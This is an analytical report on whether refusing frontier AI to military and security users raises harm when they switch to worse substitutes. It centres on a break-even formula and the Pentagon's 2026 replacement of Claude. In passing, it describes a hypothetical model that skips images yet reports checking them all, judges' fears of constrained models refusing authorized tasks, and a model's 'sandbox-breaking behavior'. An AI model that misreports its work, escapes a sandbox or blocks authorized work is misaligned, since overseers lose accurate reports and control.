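# Safety costs of pushing high-stakes users toward less capable or less tested AI models

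## Restricted access to frontier models and the users it affects

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and armed forces, intelligence agencies and cybersecurity teams now use them for work in which a mistake can kill people or leave a hospital's computers open to attack. The companies may turn a customer away, forbid certain uses or hold a model back for months, which are all called withholding.

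Companies usually defend withholding a model as a safety measure. Whether it improves safety depends partly on what the refused user does next. Suppose a company will not let an air force use its best model to rank targets. The planning staff may go back to ranking them by hand, which takes AI out of the decision. Or they may use another model that mistakes civilian trucks for missile launchers a little more often. AI then still ranks the targets, and the extra mistakes harm people near the wrongly chosen ones. The safety case for withholding therefore depends largely on how good the substitute is, where the substitute is the model or method the user falls back on.

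### What military and security users do with the models

Much of the military use is decision support, in which AI produces material such as a target list, an intelligence summary or a proposed course of action to inform a decision that a person still makes. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for intelligence and targeting. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US forces used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the air campaign that began in February 2026.

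*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes in some detail how the military uses Maven to select and strike targets. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar and other feeds, and at US Central Command it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, put a yellow box around each possible target. An operator selects a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the strike from the same screen.

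Analysts use language models to answer questions in plain language, review uploaded documents and suggest courses of action. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can also find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. Maven's language model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, until the Pentagon replaced it in 2026. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles during the strikes on Iran. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has reportedly also used AI to evaluate whether a strike is legal.

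An anonymous official quoted by CSIS estimated that language models brought a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. This is one person's estimate, and it covers only speed. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, but its figures cover pace and staffing, not how often the targets were correct. The official's separate figures for the two technologies do help clarify what "working without AI" would mean for such a user, since a force that loses its language model still has computer vision.

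Cybersecurity teams use frontier models to find flaws in software before attackers do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and some 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in about a month, faster than anyone could check and repair them. Defenders also use the models to reconstruct attacks. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents rebuilt the timeline, traced the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys within hours, a job that would usually take days.

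### Four kinds of restriction

A supplier can provide its model but prohibit certain uses by contract. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, describes how Anthropic insisted on two such limits with the Pentagon, one against mass domestic surveillance and one against fully autonomous weapons. Such limits can still allow many other uses. Neither of Anthropic's prohibited drawing up target lists for a person to approve, which is how Claude came to be used in Maven during a war.

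Safety filters work on single requests, blocking any request or answer they class as dangerous, whoever is asking. When the filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a question about cybersecurity, an older model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Filters let some dangerous requests through and block some legitimate ones (false refusals). A company can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set its filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" against missing the harmful ones.

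In a limited release, the supplier gives a model first, or only, to selected organizations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. Unlike a filter, which blocks requests based on their content regardless of who sent them, a limited release restricts access by user, so a hospital's security team that is not on the list gets nothing, however harmless its purpose. Companies combine both methods. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which Anthropic offers with the full filter to the public and with parts of the filter lifted to chosen partners.

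Finally, the buyer's own government may forbid the purchase. The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer, as well as systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, says the act gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove the companies' systems, and that it also covers contractors and allows case-by-case waivers.

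The supplier does not choose a ban of this kind, and DeepSeek did not refuse the Pentagon anything. Bans are still useful for studying how users behave when they lose a model, but they are little help in understanding what a supplier gains by refusing. Some cases involve both a refusal and a ban. The Pentagon excluded Claude after Anthropic would not drop its contract limits, and a federal appeals court let the exclusion stand in September 2026, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The supplier's own government can also restrict access. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order 18 days later.

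Wei and Shu (2026) describe less visible restrictions in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a conceptual paper with no experiments. A supplier can raise a model's price, delay access to it, or update it so that it declines more requests. They argue that even an improvement may change the model's pattern of errors. A military user may therefore end up with what is effectively a different model, even if no one has denied it access.

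### What users turn to instead

The obvious substitute is a rival frontier model, and the Pentagon had contracts for several. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each received one worth up to $200 million in July 2025. But a contract does not make a model ready for use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that fitting a model into classified networks took a lot of work and that he could not simply turn on another one. A rival model is also not always worse. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, although he was in charge of the change and had good reason to present it as a success.

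Users may also be switched to an older model from the same supplier, and they may have no say in the switch. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, by November 2026, when the filter on the updated Fable 5.2 blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered if the subject was cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 if it was biology. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, and they can then accept the older model's answer or take the question elsewhere.

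Some users run an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) they can download and use on their own computers. Hugging Face did this with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after the filters on commercial models blocked its analysis of the break-in. Once a user has a copy, no supplier can filter the user's requests or withdraw the model. But the user has to provide the hardware and vet the model, which is why Hugging Face advises defenders to have one tested and ready before an attack. A Pentagon unit in the same position would have needed a waiver to use GLM-5.2 lawfully, because the ban covers Chinese systems.

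Users who lose access to a model and have no substitute must work unaided. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such software his analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. CSIS also cites an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had drawn on more than two thousand. Both comparisons are with work done before any of Maven existed, so they overstate what a user would lose if only the language model were removed. Still, they suggest that working unaided changes which decisions people make as well as slowing them down. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage was never watched. Fewer people looking at less material will probably propose fewer targets, and whether that improves or reduces safety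 depends on which targets drop out.

### How a substitute can be worse

A substitute may be less accurate, less tested, less aligned or less secure than the model it replaces. A model can be weak in one of these respects and strong in another, though people often describe all four weaknesses as "worse".

Accuracy is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose satellite images show 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers and 900 are civilian trucks. A model flags 120 vehicles as launchers, but only 80 of them are. It has made 40 false positives (trucks it flagged) and 20 false negatives (launchers it missed), so it is wrong about 60 of the 1,000 vehicles, an error rate of 6 percent. A substitute model flags only 60 vehicles, 50 launchers and 10 trucks. Its 10 false positives and 50 false negatives also give an error rate of 6 percent, but switching to it takes 30 trucks off the target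 list and leaves 30 more launchers undetected. A commander, or the people driving the trucks, could not tell from the error rate alone whether the switch was an improvement.

A small difference in detection rates can mean a large difference in the number of flaws missed. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 software flaws that were already public, and Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them, while the weaker Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3 percent. Mythos therefore missed about 190 flaws and Opus about 340, and an attacker needs only one. The scores leave out false alarms, which also take up a security team's time.

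An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, errors or conduct, before or during use. A less tested substitute may be just as good as the original, but its users know less about where it fails. It also matters what the testers looked for. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. Security testing can establish that a system protects the data people put into it, but measuring how often the model misreads an intelligence report requires a separate test.

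Alignment is how far a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. A model that mistakes a truck for a launcher has made an error, but one that skips a third of the images and reports that it checked them all has an alignment problem, which a good accuracy score on the remaining images would not reveal. The definition is weak because developers and users may want different things. The judges who upheld the exclusion of Claude thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design the model to hold back from tasks the department considered authorized. A model that did so might be behaving exactly as Anthropic intended. The Pentagon does not intend to wait for alignment problems to be solved, and wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, which Rosen quotes, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

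Greater capability does not by itself make a model better or worse aligned. Anthropic rated misaligned behavior in Mythos 5 as low and about the same as in the less capable Opus 4.8. By that assessment, a user whose request falls back to the older model gets less capable help from a model that behaves about as well. A user who switches to a rival frontier model may instead get similar capability but worse behavior. Albon notes that xAI won its Pentagon contract in July 2025 while its chatbot Grok was under scrutiny for racist and antisemitic comments it made after an update.

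Security is about whether outsiders can steal the data a model handles, tamper with the model or trick it. Hugging Face's second choice, GLM-5.2, had a security advantage over its first because it ran on the company's own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials it contained went to another firm.

The harm from any of these shortcomings depends on the person reading the output. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, warns that as AI tools become routine, armed forces risk giving up human consideration for speed. Wei and Shu mention a similar worry that decision support may drift into delegation. Neither source measures the effect, but the satellite image example illustrates how it would work. An analyst who studies all 120 flagged vehicles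 closely might strike 35 of the 40 trucks off the list. After some weeks of mostly correct flags, the analyst may start approving them at a glance and catch only 10, leaving 30 trucks on the list even though the model is no worse. The 20 launchers the model missed never come up for review. If the unit then changes models, the analyst may trust the new one because the old one was mostly correct.

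## How to compare the harm of supplying a model with the harm of refusing it

A supplier thinking of refusing a user has to compare the expected harm of supplying the frontier model, H_A, with the expected harm of refusing. Expected harm is the average harm over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. A refused user may move to a substitute model, with expected harm H_B, or work without AI, with expected harm H_0. The supplier cannot be sure which the user will do, so the comparison also needs a switching rate, s, which is the share of refused users, or of their work, that moves to a substitute model.

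Expected harm after a refusal is s·H_B + (1 − s)·H_0. Refusing therefore does more harm than supplying when

s·H_B + (1 − s)·H_0 > H_A

If the substitute does more harm than working unaided, each user who switches adds to the cost of refusing. At the break-even rate, s*, refusing and supplying do equal harm:

s* = (H_A − H_0) / (H_B − H_0)

Refusal raises harm when the share of refused users who switch to a substitute model is greater than the harm the frontier model adds to unaided work divided by the harm the substitute adds. Any harm that would happen with the frontier model, with the substitute and with no model cancels out, so the supplier can make the comparison without knowing the total harm in each case.

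The estimate for each of the three harms is the number of decisions times the residual error rate times the average harm per error, plus the harm from uses the supplier wanted to prevent. The residual error rate is the share of decisions still wrong after people have reviewed the output.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an intelligence staff makes 200 decisions a month unaided and 1,000 with either model.

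| | Decisions | Residual error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided staff | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Frontier model A | 1,000 | 1.4% | 14 |
| Substitute B | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

If every error does the same harm and nobody misuses either model, the break-even rate is (14 − 10)/(20 − 10), or 0.4. Supplying A leads to 14 errors, while refusing it leads to 15 if half the work moves to B and 13 if 30 percent does.

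Staff using A are wrong less than a third as often as unaided staff, but they make more errors in total because they make five times as many decisions. A better model can therefore do more harm by widening use. In this example, A does more harm than unaided work above about 714 decisions a month. If the staff used A only to help with their original 200 decisions, they would make 2.8 errors, compared with 4 using B and 10 unaided. Refusing A would then increase harm at any switching rate, because both alternatives lead to more errors.

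A supplier therefore needs to know whether its model helps staff do the same work faster or leads them to do more of it. The official who estimated that language models made targeting five times faster did not say whether staff chose more targets or the same targets sooner.

The substitute may also be the better model. If Maven's users were right to prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, the harm from using ChatGPT (H_B) could be lower than the harm from using Claude (H_A). If both models also lead to more errors than unaided work, refusing to supply the worse one reduces harm no matter what share of users switch to the other.

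Now suppose A comes with contract limits and B does not, and unrestricted use of B does extra harm equal to 3 errors. H_B rises to 23 and the break-even rate falls to 4/13, or about 0.31. This assumes the user would accept A with its limits. If the user insists on having A without limits, and misuse of A does the same extra harm, H_A rises to 17 and the break-even rate rises to 7/13, or about 0.54. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was closer to this second case, since the department would not accept the two limits.

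Which of two models does less harm can depend on how bad each kind of error is. Both models in the earlier satellite example misidentified 6 percent of the vehicles. If striking a truck is three times as bad as missing a launcher, the original model's errors add up to 140 units of harm and the substitute's to 80. If missing a launcher is three times as bad as striking a truck, the totals are 100 for the original and 160 for the substitute.

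Small errors in the estimates also matter. If B's true error rate were 1.5 percent instead of 2, the break-even rate in the basic example would double to 0.8. It would be hard to tell those rates apart from a month's record, because chance alone can easily move a count of 15 or 20 errors by four. Often there is no reliable count. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MARIA* that the right answers needed to score a system may arrive late, be too expensive to collect or never become known. This is a particular problem for long-standing processes that people call safe by convention, which would include much unaided military work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to fill the gap, which is to estimate each part of the risk as it would be without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert judgment, and then estimate how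 much the models change it.

### What the calculation leaves out

Counting only errors treats a correct decision as worthless. Staff using A make 986 correct decisions, and unaided staff make 190. If the benefit of a correct decision is more than about one two-hundredth of the harm of an error, A is better than unaided work, and refusing it raises net harm at any switching rate. This is easy to argue for a security team repairing software but harder for a target list, because someone who thinks the war is unjust may count a correctly chosen strike as a harm, which would push the break-even rate up.

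Rare disasters can outweigh all the other harms in the comparison. Suppose each decision made with B carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster as harmful as 100,000 errors. Over 1,000 decisions, that adds 100 to B's expected harm, and the break-even rate drops from 0.4 to about 0.04. If A carries the same risk as B and unaided work does not, the rate instead rises to about 0.95. The staff could make thousands of decisions without learning which of these assumptions was right.

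Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings with this much uncertainty, and to harms that nobody can quantify. They describe an alternative used in climate and disaster planning, robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures. Analysts deciding whether to refuse a user group would check whether supplying the model still does less harm than refusing it if few users would switch to another model, or if the frontier model has the larger risk of disaster. An answer that holds in most of those futures deserves more trust than one based on a single break-even figure.

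The switching rate also changes over time. If a unit works without a model for three months while it installs a substitute, then uses the substitute for all its work, its switching rate is 0.75 over the first year and 1 after that. The delay may differ between users, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models it separately for attackers and defenders. A user who gets A may also keep using B. The Pentagon had contracts with four suppliers, so H_A should cover whatever it would do with all the models it could use together.

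Most importantly, the formula assumes that other suppliers won't change their behavior in response to A's maker. If A's maker refuses and B's maker does the same, the switching rate falls. If A's maker supplies the model and rivals loosen their own limits in response, that causes additional harm that the calculation does not include.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

The comparison resembles the marginal risk standard, which is common in AI policy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging an open-weight model by the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing technology or closed models. If a model only repeats facts about a pathogen that anyone can find on Wikipedia, releasing it adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming.

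In Kapoor and colleagues' method, the analyst first names the threat and the likely attacker, then estimates the risk and the defenses that exist without the model. The analyst next looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily new defenses could offset the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They also warned that the method cannot settle a release decision by itself, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or include the downsides of withholding a model. The switching-rate comparison adds one of those downsides, the harm users do with whatever they turn to instead.

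Marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. In the worked example, A adds 4 errors to unaided work but makes 6 fewer than B, so a supplier could describe A as a danger or as an improvement. When users are refused, choosing a pre-AI baseline amounts to assuming that none of them switch to another model, and choosing a post-AI baseline amounts to assuming that all of them do. Estimating the switching rate gives a baseline somewhere between the two, and at least makes the choice depend on what users do rather than on a definition.

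*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that companies should state marginal risk as an absolute amount, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, B makes 43 percent more errors than A, but that percentage means little unless we know how many decisions the user makes and how much harm the errors cause.

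### Criticism of marginal risk

Much of the criticism concerns baselines that move as companies release new models. Suppose a supplier may release any model that does up to 10 percent more harm than the most harmful one already available. Starting from B's 20 errors, ten releases that each use the full allowance would end with a model that causes about 52. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that overall risk could grow exponentially, and describes the practice as especially dangerous for open-weight models because their makers cannot withdraw them once released.

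The growth in this example comes from the 10 percent allowance. GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves, but the danger it permits cannot rise if everyone measures correctly. The comparison between supplying and refusing is equally strict, because it favors supplying A only when that does less harm than refusing it.

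These harms are hard to measure correctly, and the company estimating them usually wants the sale. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six AI companies referred to rivals' models when judging marginal risk in their safety policies. They argue that a company often cannot see what safeguards a rival has, and may overrate its own. A supplier that regularly overestimates H_B will supply models when it should have refused, even under a strict rule. OpenAI's policy has some protection against this. If the company lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, it must say so publicly and keep its own stronger than the rival's.

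Williams and colleagues also dispute the idea that one more risky model makes no difference when a similar one is already available, because accidents tend to increase with the number of people using such models. This objection is weaker when a supplier is deciding about one customer who would otherwise use B, since that customer is exposed to a risky model either way. It is stronger if the supplier loosens its model's restrictions for everyone to keep that customer. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say total risk stays level only if bad actors know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. A supplier should check the same conditions before assuming that a refused customer will switch.

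Even when the makers of A and B estimate harm accurately, each can have good reason to supply its model given what the other does, although the staff in the example would make fewer errors if both refused. If both refuse, the staff work unaided and make 10 errors. But if A's maker expects B to be available, it can correctly conclude that supplying A will reduce errors from 20 to 14. B's maker may also be right that refusing would achieve little while A is on sale.

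A reader's comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, shows how large this gap can become. In the comment's hypothetical, three companies each have an 80 percent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90 percent chance of being unsafe. The total risk is about 89 percent. If one company withdraws, the risk falls only to about 86 percent, so each company can truthfully call its own contribution small. The commenter was correcting the post's arithmetic, but the example supports the post's complaint that marginal risk discourages companies from cooperating. The post also objects on moral grounds that other people's recklessness does not excuse one's own.

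Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the company's own AI development. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The current version considers risk across all developers and says that if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is about pausing development, so it does not establish that refusing a particular customer would have the same effect.

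Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the coordination problem is real. They note that keeping the old promise to pause, with its exception for reckless rivals, would have given Anthropic a reason to call its added risk small even when it was not. Under the new policy, the company must report both overall and marginal risk, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report that relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, marked down Google DeepMind's policy for a similar provision that allows comparisons with competitors to justify releasing a model.

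## How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 left an unusually full public record of a high-stakes user switching from one frontier model to others. Two lawsuits revealed emails, contract terms and internal memos. The record shows clearly what happened and when, but provides little evidence of whether military decisions got better or worse.

### One model on the classified networks

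US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partners such as Palantir, the company that built Maven. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

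Google, OpenAI and xAI had Pentagon contracts the same size as Anthropic's, but in February 2026 their models ran only on the department's unclassified systems. Claude was the only model available on the classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. According to Vincent, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

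Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its commercial customers. Staff could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, run offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

These two limits were written terms with no technical enforcement. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Axios' sources had disagreed in February about how much of the Pentagon's work the company could see. On the evidence that the district court accepted, it had no direct view, so the model would have kept working for a unit that broke the terms.

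### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic says the demand came in September and that the Pentagon had never objected to the restrictions before. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, telling the Pentagon that Claude was not safe for either use. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

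Officials objected on practical grounds as well as on principle. One told Axios that a good deal of military work fell into a gray area around the two limits, and that the department could not negotiate each case (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations.

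Relations worsened after US forces used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. An official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about the raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this. The court record describes what seems to be the same episode and contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop that use of Claude. Neither side disputes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

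Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on them six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

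The formal decision followed on March 3 under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Both let the defense secretary exclude a supplier to protect military systems from sabotage or manipulation. Later that week, the department's chief information officer gave every office 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. The two sides were still trading contract drafts. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

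### Who withheld what

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Anthropic responds that it offered the department its model with two limits, offered to help with an orderly move to another vendor if the limits were unacceptable, and never claimed a right to the contract.

It is undisputed that Anthropic withheld two uses of Claude and that the Pentagon gave up all the others. Anthropic had been willing to support most of the work that later moved to other models, including intelligence analysis in Maven. If the replacements turn out to be worse at that work, much of the blame lies with the department, which could have kept Claude for it and used other models for the two uses Anthropic refused. But from February 24, Anthropic had good reason to expect that the department would stop using Claude entirely if the limits stayed. A supplier in that position,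 comparing the consequences of supplying and refusing, has to count the harm done with the substitute, even if someone else chose to make the switch.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has since used a rival's model for the two uses Anthropic prohibited, surveillance of Americans and control of autonomous weapons. Amodei said he knew of no military operation that Anthropic's limits had obstructed. The department did find suppliers with fewer objections. A source told Axios that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI at first accepted the department's terms, then hastily added guardrails against surveillance after protests from its own staff and the public. The Pentagon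 therefore seems to have accepted from OpenAI some version of a limit it had just rejected from Anthropic, though Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to employees.

### Two courts on vendor restrictions

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin set aside the § 3252 designation on August 27. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

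Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no more dangerous than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage, since Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. She accepted that the department could buy its AI from any company it liked.

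In April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial harm to one company against court management of the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

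The majority treated the restrictions as part of the danger. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. He and Rao had already suggested at the May hearing that an unpredictable model and an untrusted vendor might together be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile and covert acts, and had in mind companies such as Kaspersky of Russia and Huawei of China. Stating restrictions openly in a contract is different from such acts.

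A contract clause cannot shut a model down, so the majority's worry depends on Anthropic also training its limits into the model. There is a little evidence that restrictions can hinder a government user. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon had a different version and tested each new model before using it. Lin pointed out that the government had not explained why such tests would miss a hidden bias.

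Neither ruling is necessarily final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

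If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, a supplier that insists on limits risks losing far more than one contract. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The trade group CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Other AI companies therefore have a reason to drop their own limits. One official had acknowledged to Axios in February that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. The switching-rate formula assumes that rival suppliers do not change their behavior after a refusal, but here the Pentagon was trying to change it.

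### The migration

Neither lawsuit kept Claude in use at the Pentagon. When Lin first blocked the government's measures in March, she expressly left the department free to switch to other providers. The § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout.

Before the break, one official told Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. But a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described Claude as something like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons. By this account, most of the delay would come from getting security approvals, rebuilding what staff had set up around Claude, and learning where a new model makes mistakes.

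On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools then in use in the war with Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Capital Brief reported that defense technology companies were dropping Claude while the military was still using it in Maven to rank targets in Iran. In civilian work, one of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration.

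By early June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved. He said that all the Maven work had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a story Prensa Libre ran in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, adds that the department had meant to finish by the end of August but took about two months longer because several systems contained Claude. Measured from the deadline to the BBC's report, the overrun was closer to five weeks. Maven was one of the systems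 that contained Claude, but if Michael was right about when it switched, others must have caused the final delay. There was also at least one apparent exception to the removal: the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

Meanwhile, the department added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil on August 31, alongside Google's Gemini. Staff may use all three for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The platform already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. These additions were not part of the switch, because Claude had never run on GenAI.mil. The dispute ended the plan to put it there. The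 new models gave staff more choice for paperwork, logistics and planning.

### How much of the work switched

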